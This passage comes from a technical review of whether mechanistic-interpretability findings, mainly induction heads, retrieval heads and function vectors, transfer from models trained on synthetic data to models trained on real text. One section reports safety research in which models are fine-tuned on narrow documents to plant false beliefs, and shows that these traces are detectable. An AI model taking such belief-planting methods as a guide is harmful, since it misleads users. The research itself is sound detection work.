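If the two models use the same algorithm, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

To calibrate the measure, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 once, and built 100 transformers for each algorithm. Transformers that sort the list had an average congruity of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with transformers that count. They then tested language models on completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". Average congruity was 0.73 or higher within the Pythia family and within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored higher. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the two families solve this task differently.

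On this task, a small Pythia model is a good guide to a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters but a poor guide to GPT-2, even though both families learned from natural text. A practical drawback of the method is that Sun and Toneva had to know which parts were irrelevant before they could make variants. For the language models, they took this information from circuits that others had already mapped.

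### Retrieval heads from synthetic and real documents

The most direct comparison of attention heads trained on synthetic data with heads trained on real data concerns long documents. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Zhao, Yin and Durrett fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to extend their context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The fine-tuning, which trained the existing models further on a smaller dataset, changed only their attention heads.

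The researchers used three tasks. In MDQA, one paragraph among many contains the answer to a question. MuSiQue questions require linking three facts from different places. In SummHay Citation, the model has to name the two documents out of ten that support a statement. For each task, the researchers made several synthetic versions of the training data. They varied how naturally the text expressed the key facts (for example, by replacing real names with invented four-character ones) and whether the surrounding text was diverse or a few repeated sentences. The most artificial version consisted only of lists or dictionaries of random strings.

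The paper defines a retrieval head as one that attends to a piece of the answer in the document at the moment the model writes that piece. A head's score is the fraction of the answer's tokens for which this happens, and any head with a score above zero counts as a retrieval head. For SummHay, the paper instead uses heads that attend to the supporting passage.

On MuSiQue, Llama had 129 retrieval heads after training on real data and between 67 and 112 after training on synthetic data, depending on the dataset. For each synthetic dataset, 76% to 87% of the retrieval heads were also among the 129. Llama has 1,024 heads in total, so chance would give an overlap of about 13%. But each synthetic dataset produced only 45% to 67% of the 129 heads.

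Zhao and colleagues used this last percentage, the share of real-data heads that a dataset recovers, to predict how well the model would do on the real task. The table gives the rank correlation between that share and the model's performance. F1 measures how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and model | F1, real training data | F1, best synthetic data | Correlation of head recovery with F1 |
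|---|---|---|---|
| MDQA, Llama | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| MDQA, Mistral | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| MuSiQue, Llama | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| MuSiQue, Mistral | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| SummHay, Llama | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SummHay, Mistral | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.82 |

Head recovery predicted performance well on SummHay, fairly well on MuSiQue with Llama, and hardly at all on MDQA. Fine-tuning Llama on one synthetic MDQA dataset recovered 80% of the heads found with real data, but the model scored only 0.49, up from 0.45 before fine-tuning. Real data limited to "who" questions recovered only 63% of the heads but gave a score of 0.65. The correlations also rest on very few points, with six to nine training sets per task for Llama. One of these is the full real dataset, which recovers all of its own heads by definition. Without it, the MDQA correlation would be slightly negative.

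An intervention helps explain why using the right heads was not enough. The researchers ran the same input through a model trained on real data and one trained on synthetic data, then copied the outputs of selected heads from the first into the second. For the Llama model trained on random-string dictionaries, copying the outputs of heads that both models used raised the MDQA score from 0.48 to 0.73, while copying those of the same number of random heads raised it only to 0.50. So the synthetic model used useful heads, but they (or the layers that feed them) worked less well on real documents. On MuSiQue, however, the same operation left the best synthetic model at 0.41 and lowered another from 0.29 to 0.19.

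Every model in this comparison started from the same pretrained weights as its counterpart, so the researchers could match heads by number. They suspect that pretraining had already prepared particular heads for the task. The study is therefore good evidence that synthetic data can adapt existing heads much as real data do, but it doesn't show that a model trained from scratch on synthetic data would develop the same heads.

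### Simplified descriptions that stop fitting

Researchers usually compare mechanisms by comparing simplified descriptions of them. They might reduce an attention head's vectors to a few dimensions, notice that one dimension tracks a meaningful quantity, and look for the same pattern in another model. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such descriptions still fit the model when the inputs change.

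The main experiment used sequences of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] { } )", with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. Small two-layer transformers trained on 200,000 sequences had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions away from the matching opening bracket. They reached perfect accuracy on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, nearly perfect accuracy on new arrangements, and about 75% on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. The models appeared to use a sensible algorithm, in which the first layer computed the depth at each position and the second used it to find the most recent bracket still open.

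The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention. Where a head attends depends on a comparison between vectors called queries and keys, and one simplification kept only the directions in which these vectors varied most. With four dimensions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, although the original still performed well. The retained dimensions seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions that the model needed for harder cases. A second simplification, which replaced each vector with the nearest of a few typical ones, led to similar failures.

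Another simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. It matched the original model on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so a researcher who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on somewhat larger models, with four layers of four heads, trained to predict the next character of Java code. They tested the models on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. Reducing the dimensions of a head again changed more predictions in the unfamiliar languages, and the gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same piece of code. When the researchers simplified one head that behaved like an induction head, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of these predictions in Java but as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting made no clear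 difference this time, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to which bracket comes next.

These models were still tiny, and the study included no large language models. Even so, its results expose a risk in any comparison between a model trained on synthetic data and one trained on real text. Both may fit the same simplified description on the prompts used to derive it, yet behave differently on other prompts. Deriving the description from a wider range of inputs might help but may not be enough, because a feature can be vital on rare inputs even if it accounts for very little of the overall variation.

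### Traces of narrow training

The training data may also leave traces in a model that are unrelated to the mechanism under study. Safety researchers often create test models by fine-tuning a model on documents about one subject, for example to give it a false belief. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, warn that these models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models trained more broadly.

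In a study of 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, researchers ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through each model before and after its fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, then translated the result into words. For a model that had learned false advice about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", even though the web text had nothing to do with cooking. An AI agent that saw these differences and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but didn't see the differences identified it in 39%.

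The likely cause is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, the researchers reset three models' activations along the direction of the trace to what they were before fine-tuning. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. The result for the third was unclear because its other activations had also shifted a lot.

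Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data reduced the traces. One unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agents mostly failed. But some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the intended false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace.

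All of these models had learned language before the narrow training began, so the findings apply only partly to narrow pretraining. A model trained from scratch on one generator also benefits from constantly representing whatever every document shares. The single-layer TinyStories model in which the start of a text promotes "once" may be a simple example. But a model trained from scratch has no broader knowledge for the narrow data to distort, and no earlier version to subtract. Researchers could mistake a constant feature of the generator for a general feature of language models. Varying everything not under study, or mixing in other text, should make this mistake less likely, though Minder and colleagues tested these remedies only in fine-tuning.

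### Controls for a claim of transfer

A claim of transfer needs several seeds for both the model trained on synthetic data and the one trained on real text. With one model of each kind, researchers can't tell an effect of the data from an effect of random initialization. Yet most work on circuits examines a single model, and often a single checkpoint, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training. Variation between seeds is a severe problem for sparse autoencoders, since two that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

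Random choices within a control need repeating too. To show that particular heads matter, researchers often compare removing them with removing random ones. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), one random selection of heads in Pythia 1B moved the result of an induction test from 4% to 36%, but eight more selections averaged 8%. The first selection alone would have suggested that the choice of heads hardly matters. The paper recommends at least five selections when the effect is large or surprising.

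Untrained models provide another check, because interpretability methods can find apparent structure in random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper shows that a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can predict to some extent whether a film review is positive even when the language model's weights are random. Researchers have also obtained plausible circuits and seemingly meaningful autoencoder features from random networks. If a model trained on synthetic data and one trained on real text agree on some measure, researchers should apply the same measure to an untrained copy of each. Any agreement between the untrained copies comes from the architecture or the method and is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Randomizing only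 one block of layers, or using an early checkpoint, gives a stricter comparison.

Scores that describe where a head attends, such as the prefix-matching score for induction heads, need a causal test alongside them. Researchers can remove the head in both models or, as Zhao and colleagues did, copy its output from one model to the other. Neither test is conclusive. Removing a head may change nothing even if the model was using it, because another part of the network can compensate. An intervention can also produce the expected answer through the wrong pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) studies this problem by planting such pathways in GPT-2 and three larger models. It is safer to use more than one kind of intervention and to check intermediate activations as well as the final answer.

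Finally, researchers should write down their prediction before they examine the real model. Psychologists adopted this practice, known as preregistration, after many published findings failed to replicate. Interpretability has a similar weakness because researchers can choose among many heads, layers and scores, and some combination will usually resemble the synthetic result. Suppose a synthetic experiment suggests that certain heads retrieve a person's name from earlier in a document. Researchers should specify in advance how they will select those heads in the real model, how many they will remove, which documents they will test, and how much more accuracy must fall than it does when they remove random heads. If the difference is smaller than they specified, the finding has failed to transfer, even if a different score would have made the two models look alike.

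## Induction heads and repeated word pairs

Induction heads are a good first case because researchers have found them in models trained on artificial sequences, on semi-natural data and on real text. It is less clear whether they form for the same reasons and matter as much in each, partly because the early artificial tasks made learning from context unusually useful.

### Handwritten characters and random Markov chains

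Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters from Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters with 20 drawings of each. Each sequence showed eight images with numeric labels, then a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorize the labels or copy the right one from the context.

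The researchers varied burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear in clusters. In a bursty sequence, the character in the final image had already appeared three times. A second character also appeared three times, so a model could not succeed by repeating the most common label. To find out which strategy a model had learned, they showed it four examples each of two unfamiliar characters with random labels. Only a model that used the context could score above 50%.

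Burstier training data made models better at the copying test and worse at recalling memorized labels. To do well on the test, models also needed training data with many rare characters. When all characters were equally common, no model was good at both copying and recall. When character frequencies followed Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, a single model memorized the common characters and still learned to use the context for new ones. Recurrent networks of the same size never beat chance on the copying test.

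In most of the experiments, 90% of the sequences were bursty, so the answer was nearly always in the context. This favours copying, though a model could in principle memorize every label instead.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, left no alternative to copying. They generated every sequence from a new Markov chain, usually with two or three symbols and random transition probabilities. Memorizing a table is useless here, so the model has to count pairs in the sequence itself. Suppose there are k symbols, symbol i has had a successor N_i times so far, and that successor was j on c_ij of those occasions. The best estimate of the probability that j comes next is

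(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

For example, suppose there are three symbols, and y has followed x five times, z has followed it twice and x has followed it once. The best prediction after another x gives y a probability of 6/11, z 3/11 and x 2/11.

Two-layer transformers came close to this optimum. By the end of training, they had formed an induction head's two-step circuit, except that the second layer attended to every token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it combines all the earlier matches into a probability. A one-layer transformer never learned this solution.

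The models first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted from how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence, and after a long plateau switched abruptly to counting pairs. Relying on single-symbol counts seems to have delayed the switch. Models trained on chains in which those counts were uninformative learned to count pairs much sooner, even when tested on the original chains.

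Edelman and colleagues left open how far their findings extend to natural language. Their study also assumed unlimited data, as *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. In real text, "San" often comes before "Francisco" across many documents, so a model can store the pair in its weights. It is therefore not obvious from either experiment why ordinary text should produce induction heads.

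### When the heads form on real text

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on a billion tokens of web text from the CC-100 corpus. Most of the models had two layers and 50 million parameters, and the largest had 350 million. The researchers also used six Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters.

To detect induction heads they used the prefix-matching score, which comes from the test with repeated random tokens. If the random sequence is n tokens long before it repeats, the score of head h is

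PS_h = (1/n) Σ_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_h(i, i − n + 1)

Here A_h is the head's attention, and i − n + 1 is the position just after the first occurrence of token i. A score of 1 means all the attention goes to the token an induction head should copy. Very short contexts inflate the score, since there are few other tokens to attend to. In a simulation of random attention, a score had to exceed 0.72 to be significant with a context of four tokens, and 0.16 with a context of 16 tokens.

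During training, the highest score in a model stays low, climbs abruptly and then levels off. The researchers fitted three straight lines to this curve and took the first bend as the point at which induction heads emerge. Across 35 models, the number of training updates before that point was roughly

U = e^13.26 × B^(−0.37) × C^(−0.62)

where B is the batch size and C is the context length in tokens. Model size had no significant effect. Each update covers B × C tokens, so the number of training tokens before the heads emerge is

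N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For Pythia, with a batch size of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, this gives about 400 updates, or roughly 0.8 billion tokens.

The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, but this overstates the law's precision because B and C enter into both counts by definition. In a harder test, predicting updates in models left out of the fit, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation. Individual predictions can be far off. With a batch size of 16 and a context of 2,048, the formula gives about 1,800 updates, but three runs with different seeds averaged about 2,900. The models ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, but the evidence on model size is weaker above 350 million because all the models that large belong to the Pythia family, which used one batch size and one context length.

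The law predicts only when induction heads form, and they may not form at all if repetition is too rare. None formed when only 30% of the passages contained a repeated word pair.

### Frequency and reliability

Toy tasks usually treat repetition as a single quantity. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), for instance, burstiness is the average number of times a pair appears in the context. Aoyama and colleagues split it into two quantities:

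- Frequency, P(A,B,…,A) or P_A for short, is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence.
- Reliability, P(B|A,B,…,A) or P_B, is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token is also the same as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 4/10. B follows A again, and F follows E again. But E follows the second B, whereas C followed the first, and nothing follows the final F. Two of the four repeats therefore complete an earlier pair, so the reliability is 2/4.

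The semi-natural sequences in this experiment were 64 tokens long and used a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The first half of each sequence contained no repeats. At each step in the second half, whether to reuse an earlier token was chosen at random. After a reused token, whether to repeat the token that had followed it earlier was also chosen at random. The researchers trained one model for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, 60 in total.

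Reliability mattered more than frequency. A corpus with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as one with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, but induction heads formed only on the first. This makes sense if the model learns to copy only when copying is usually correct, since nine out of ten attempts would be wrong in the second corpus.

The researchers summarized the results in a formula for the highest prefix-matching score in a model:

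score = σ(4.299 × (0.472 ln P_A + 1.251 ln P_B + 2.322))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula's typical error was about 0.14. Setting the score to one half gives a boundary between data that produce strong induction heads and data that don't:

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.1, the boundary lies at a reliability of 0.37. In the experiment, induction heads failed to form at reliabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 but formed at 0.3, so the formula is slightly too strict here. At a frequency of 0.01, the boundary rises to 0.89, and only the highest reliability tested, 0.9, exceeds it. Even if every token were a repeat, the formula would require a reliability of 0.156, which agrees with the experiment, where no model formed induction heads at a reliability of 0.1.

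The result also depends somewhat on the measure. Aoyama and colleagues repeated the analysis with logit attribution, which measures how much a head's output directly raises the score of the correct token. The boundary stayed in the same place, but by this measure the most repetitive corpus produced only moderately strong heads, weaker than those from some less repetitive corpora. Near the boundary, some models had strong heads but often failed to predict the right token.

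### Where real text falls

The researchers also measured frequency and reliability in real text. The table shows the averages for CC-100 with GPT-2's tokenizer, next to the reliability the boundary formula requires at the same frequency.

| Context length | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability required by the formula | Induction heads after training on CC-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.48 | None |
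| 32 tokens | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.37 | Very weak at most |
| 64 tokens | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 1,024 tokens | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 | Yes |

The formula fails on CC-100, the real corpus. Models trained on it form induction heads even though it stays below the boundary at every context length up to 2,048 tokens. At 64 tokens, the formula predicts a score of almost zero. The Pile, Pythia's training corpus, is more repetitive than CC-100 and lies above the boundary even at 64 tokens, with a frequency of 0.34 and a reliability of 0.35.

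Part of the mismatch arises because the generator adds repeats only to the second half of a sequence, so the true frequency over the whole sequence is about half the stated one. Correcting for this lowers the required reliability at 64 tokens from 0.30 to about 0.23, which is still three times the reliability in CC-100.

Reliability in CC-100 varies so much between 64-token passages that its standard deviation, 0.09, is larger than its mean. A minority of very repetitive passages could supply most of the training signal, and the average might not reveal this. The generator, by contrast, makes every sequence about equally repetitive and gives every token the same chance of taking part in a repeated pair. In real text, the word after a person's first name is probably much easier to predict from an earlier mention than the word after "the". Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform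 rate across tokens is a sensible imitation of language.

The qualitative finding transfers, since more repetition produced stronger heads in both synthetic and real data. But the value 0.156 is specific to the generator, so the formula is not a sound way to judge whether a real corpus will produce induction heads.

### Nine artificial languages

The semi-natural data still contained real word-pair statistics, so the third experiment replaced these with nine invented Markov processes. The processes differed in three properties:

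- Local dependency means that the current token affects which token comes next.
- Categories are groups of tokens with similar successors, a little like parts of speech.
- The overall token frequencies followed a Zipfian, a Gaussian or a uniform distribution.

The researchers trained a model on each process at three levels of repetition. There are nine combinations rather than twelve because categories require local dependency. The table shows where induction heads formed, according to the prefix-matching score.

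| Process | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.1 | Frequency 0.1, reliability 0.3 | Frequency 0.9, reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipfian, with local dependency and categories | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any other process with local dependency | No | No | Yes |
| No local dependency | No | No | No |

No process produced induction heads without repetition. With frequent repetition, the Zipfian shape and the categories made no difference. In the borderline case, only the process with all three language-like properties produced the heads. A researcher who uses a uniform vocabulary without categories could therefore miss heads that real text with the same amount of repetition would produce. None of the nine processes has topics or a grammar, so these results count against the claim, discussed in the next section, that induction heads need hierarchical data.

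Local dependency also looks necessary in the table, but the evidence is weaker. Removing it also makes the text much harder to predict, raising the entropy from 6.2–6.5 bits per token to 9.5–13.3, so the effects of the two changes are difficult to separate. At the highest level of repetition, some models without local dependency scored low on prefix matching but well on logit attribution and recall of the repeated tokens. These models may copy in a way that the usual attention test does not detect.

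Both experiments with generated data used only two-layer models and a context of 64 tokens. The researchers chose 64 tokens because real passages of 1,024 tokens almost always contain a repeated pair, so they could not compare text with and without repetition at the longer length. Current models process far longer passages, where repetition is more common and the right match is harder to find.

### Longer contexts in language modelling and in recall

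On real text, induction heads formed after fewer updates when the context was longer. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in an associative recall task, where more key-value pairs in the context delayed the formation of induction heads.

They explained the delay with a simpler problem. A model receives T random vectors with d entries each and has to apply a fixed linear transformation to the last one. It must learn both where to attend and which transformation to apply. At first, attention is spread evenly, so the last vector gets only 1/T of it and the model learns the transformation slowly. Until the model has learned some of the transformation, it gains nothing by attending more to the last vector. Once it improves at one task, it learns the other faster, and the loss drops suddenly.

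If the relevant vector appears R times, the length of the initial plateau is roughly proportional to

√d × T / R

Small two-layer transformers with ordinary attention behaved similarly, but with different exponents. Their plateau length grew as d^1.29 × (T/R)^0.80. Doubling the context made the plateau about 74% longer, unless the number of copies doubled too.

In real text, longer contexts do contain more repeated word pairs. As the context grows from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the frequency of repeats in CC-100 rises from 0.17 to 0.46 and their reliability from 0.07 to 0.14. A language model also makes a prediction at every position, so each update on longer passages provides more examples to learn from. Longer contexts make the right match harder to find, which is mainly what the recall task measures, but Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the two benefits outweigh this difficulty.

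The disagreement also depends on whether training time is measured in updates or tokens. According to the emergence law, doubling the context length cuts the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by about 35% but raises the number of tokens by about 30%. Measured in tokens, longer contexts would therefore delay induction heads in language modelling as well.

The benefits of longer contexts may run out, since in one set of runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the heads seemed to emerge later again, even when measured in updates. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that retrieval had become the bottleneck, but they did not test this. If they are right, their law holds only up to a certain context length. The recall task is a good proxy for how an induction head works and for one influence on its timing, but it would have wrongly predicted how context length affects the number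 of updates before the heads emerge in real pretraining.

### Synthetic repetition in real pretraining

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, started from real training data and looked for the passages that help induction heads form. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a score f would change if a training passage z counted slightly more:

influence(z) = −∇f^T H^(−1) ∇L(z)

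L(z) is the loss on the passage, ∇ denotes a gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Chen and colleagues approximated H and took the gradients only over the parameters of the head under study. They defined f as a measure of how strongly the head promotes the correct token in repeated random sequences.

The most influential passages in Pythia's training data were highly repetitive. They included XML, LaTeX, code, database records and strings of gibberish such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of passages accounted for up to half of total influence. This supports the idea that averages over a whole corpus hide the text that matters most for induction heads.

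Influence scores are only estimates, so the researchers retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters on altered data. Removing the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Removing or duplicating random passages had no such effect. The models eventually reached similar scores with or without the changes, so the influential passages mostly affect how fast the heads form. In one test, the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the passages during the period when the heads emerge, and induction scores still rose noticeably.

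They then had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential passages for the 14-million-parameter model and write programs that produce new examples. They inserted the synthetic text into the training of four Pythia models while induction heads were forming. The table gives the induction scores at the end of that period.

| Model | Normal training | With synthetic text | Change |
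|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | +11% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | +16% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | +10% |

Patterns from the smallest model therefore worked in the 160-million-parameter model, which is more than ten times as large. They worked better than the larger model's own patterns, which raised its score by less than 3%. Loss on Wikipedia text and performance on factual questions did not noticeably change.

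In the smallest model, the synthetic text outperformed the influential real passages with up to 50,000 inserted samples, but at 100,000 the real passages did better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of patterns behind the synthetic samples. The experiment tests transfer more directly than the semi-natural ones, because the artificial repetition affected models that were otherwise learning from real text. But it shows only that induction heads formed faster, and only in models of at most 160 million parameters.

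### Induction heads and few-shot learning

The finding that induction heads exist has transferred well between artificial and real data, but findings about their importance have not. Edelman and colleagues' task can only be solved by counting pairs in the context, so a model that doesn't form these heads fails. A model trained on real text can use its context in many other ways.

Chen and colleagues argue that induction heads matter for in-context learning in real models. When they removed or duplicated influential passages, induction scores and in-context learning rose or fell together. Like Olsson and colleagues, they measured in-context learning by how much loss fell over the course of a text. Repetitive passages might also improve this measure in other ways, such as by training other parts of the model to exploit repetition. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden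 causes.

Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy instead and concluded that few-shot learning depends mostly on function-vector heads. The two results are compatible because copying "Francisco" after a second "San" lowers the loss late in a document but doesn't help a model infer from three examples that it should translate English into French. Model size may also matter, because Chen and colleagues intervened only in small models, and in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model the two kinds of head were about equally important.

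Chen and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2025 study by Crosbie and Shutova, in which removing induction heads impaired few-shot learning. Some heads may be both induction heads and function-vector heads, in which case removing the strongest induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this problem by keeping the top function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads. Their conclusion also fits Sabry and Belz's experiment, in which extra induction activity did not consistently improve few-shot performance.

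## Grammars with hidden structure against flat word sequences

Models trained on Aoyama and colleagues' invented languages developed induction heads even though the languages had no topics or grammar. Rohweder and colleagues appear to contradict this, arguing that induction heads and two other common phenomena in language models arise from hidden structure at several levels in text, and that this hierarchy is necessary. They compared hierarchical and flat generators at two scales, then compared the larger models with one trained on real text.

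### Function vectors and the Hydra effect

Suppose a prompt lists several words, each followed by its opposite, and then one more word. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact vector that represents the task, in this case "give the opposite". Adding this function vector to the model's activations while it processes a new word tends to make the model perform the task without examples in the prompt.

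To find the heads responsible, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which hides the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head's score. They averaged the scores over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts for each.

Function vectors may not be universal. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that they worked in Qwen3 models but that the same method had not yet succeeded in Gemma3 models.

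In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model and found that other layers compensated.

### Grammars as generators

A context-free grammar is a list of rules for rewriting symbols. One rule might turn "sentence" into "subject verb object", and others turn "subject" into particular words. The rules are context-free because each applies regardless of the neighbouring symbols. If every rule has a probability, the grammar can generate random text, and the parse tree records which rules it used.

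The grammar in Rohweder and colleagues' larger experiment has two kinds of sentence. Assertions have subject-verb-object order, and questions start with the verb. A connector can join two assertions, each of which may already contain joined assertions. The vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, of which 30% are subjects, 30% verbs, 30% objects and 10% connectors.

These rules alone would make each sentence independent of the others. The researchers therefore gave each document its own random ranking of the subjects, verbs and objects, with word frequencies following Zipf's law down that ranking, with an exponent of 1. The top-ranked of the 300 subjects accounts for about 16% of all subjects in a document, and which word ranks first varies between documents.

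A model that doesn't use the rest of the document can only assign equal probability to all 300 subjects, which gives a loss of 8.2 bits per subject. Given the ranking, its loss would fall to 6.4 bits. It can get information about the ranking only from earlier text in the document.

### The theoretical argument

The theory starts from a generator that picks a global hidden variable z for the whole document, then a local hidden variable for each segment. The tokens in a segment depend on both. Once z is fixed, the segments x_1 to x_m are independent of each other, so

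log p(z | x_1, …, x_m) = log p(z) + Σ_i log p(x_i | z) − log p(x_1, …, x_m)

Each segment adds evidence about z. An ideal model would look back over the whole document to collect this evidence. A running summary of the evidence, much like a function vector, would also be useful at every token the model predicts.

The explanation of the Hydra effect assumes two things about the model. First, different parts receive nearly unrelated gradients, so they can learn from different segments without interfering. Several parts then estimate the same variable from separate evidence, which makes them partly redundant. Second, the final readout has diminishing returns, so each additional piece of evidence for a token raises its score by less. If one estimate disappears, the remaining ones therefore count for more.

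One step of the proof is hard to accept because it treats a part's average contribution as roughly zero once z and the output of the other parts are known. If the part estimates z, its average contribution should depend on the value of z, so it cannot be zero for every value. The argument gives a plausible reason to expect redundancy, but most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

### The toy experiment

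Each toy sequence contains 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 64 symbols, split into 16 segments of eight. Each segment has six evidence tokens, a query cue and a query token. In the hierarchical version, the global variable has four possible values and each local variable has 16. The control has no global variable, so no segment carries information about another.

Rohweder and colleagues trained ten pairs of small transformers, with the same random seed for both models in a pair. Each model had six layers of eight heads and trained for 5,000 steps. The researchers measured the three phenomena as follows:

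- For induction heads, they used a simpler version of the prefix-matching test, in which one token appears twice among random ones, and took the highest score of any head.
- For function vectors, they recorded a layer's attention output at the end of the first 15 segments and added it to the same layer while the model read only the last segment. The score is the average rise in the logit, the model's raw score, of the correct token.
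- For the Hydra effect, they removed a head or a whole layer and measured how much the direct contribution of a later layer to the correct token's logit rose.

All three scores stayed near zero in the flat models and were clearly higher in the hierarchical ones. The effect size, which is the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences, ranged from 1.82 for the Hydra effect of single heads at the end of training to 4.46 for function vectors over all of training. The p-values were below 0.001, even on a test that uses only the ranks of the differences. With ten pairs, that test can give a p-value that low only if the hierarchical model scored higher in every pair. The direction of the effect is therefore very reliable, but these effect sizes measure its consistency across seeds, not its practical importance.

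Removing whole layers gave a weaker result, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers suggest this is because a layer contains several heads whose effects may partly cancel out.

The flat control could hardly have produced a different result. Its first 15 segments contain nothing that helps predict the last one, so a vector taken from them has no useful information to transfer, and the model gains nothing from heads that look across segments. The experiment shows that when earlier segments contain useful information, models learn to use it. To test whether models need several levels of hidden structure to do this, the researchers would have needed another control that keeps the global variable and drops the local ones.

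The toy function-vector score is also broader than the one used on real models. Yin and Steinhardt average activations over many prompts for one task, which removes most of what is specific to a single prompt. The toy score uses activations from one sequence, so it could reflect any useful information about the earlier text, such as which symbols were common.

Rohweder and colleagues checked their two assumptions in both kinds of model. The flat models had similarly unrelated gradients and even stronger diminishing returns, but no Hydra effect. This shows that the two assumptions are not enough on their own. The researchers concluded that hierarchy is absolutely necessary, but something else might also supply what is missing.

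The check on gradients is also weak. The theory requires the gradients of every pair of heads to be nearly unrelated, but the researchers tracked only the least related pair. A model with 48 heads has 1,128 pairs, and one of them may be nearly unrelated even if most are strongly related.

### The larger experiment and OLMo-1B

For the larger test, the researchers trained two models, each with 17 million parameters, 16 layers and four heads per layer. One learned from 10 billion tokens of flat n-gram data and the other from the same amount of text from the grammar. The researchers compared both with saved checkpoints of OLMo-1B.

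| Phenomenon | N-gram model | Grammar model | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | None | Sharp rise at about 6,000 steps | Present |
| Function vectors | Not shown, because the model did no in-context learning | Strong rise after about 6,000 steps | Not measured |
| Hydra effect between layers | None | Stronger than in OLMo-1B | Present |

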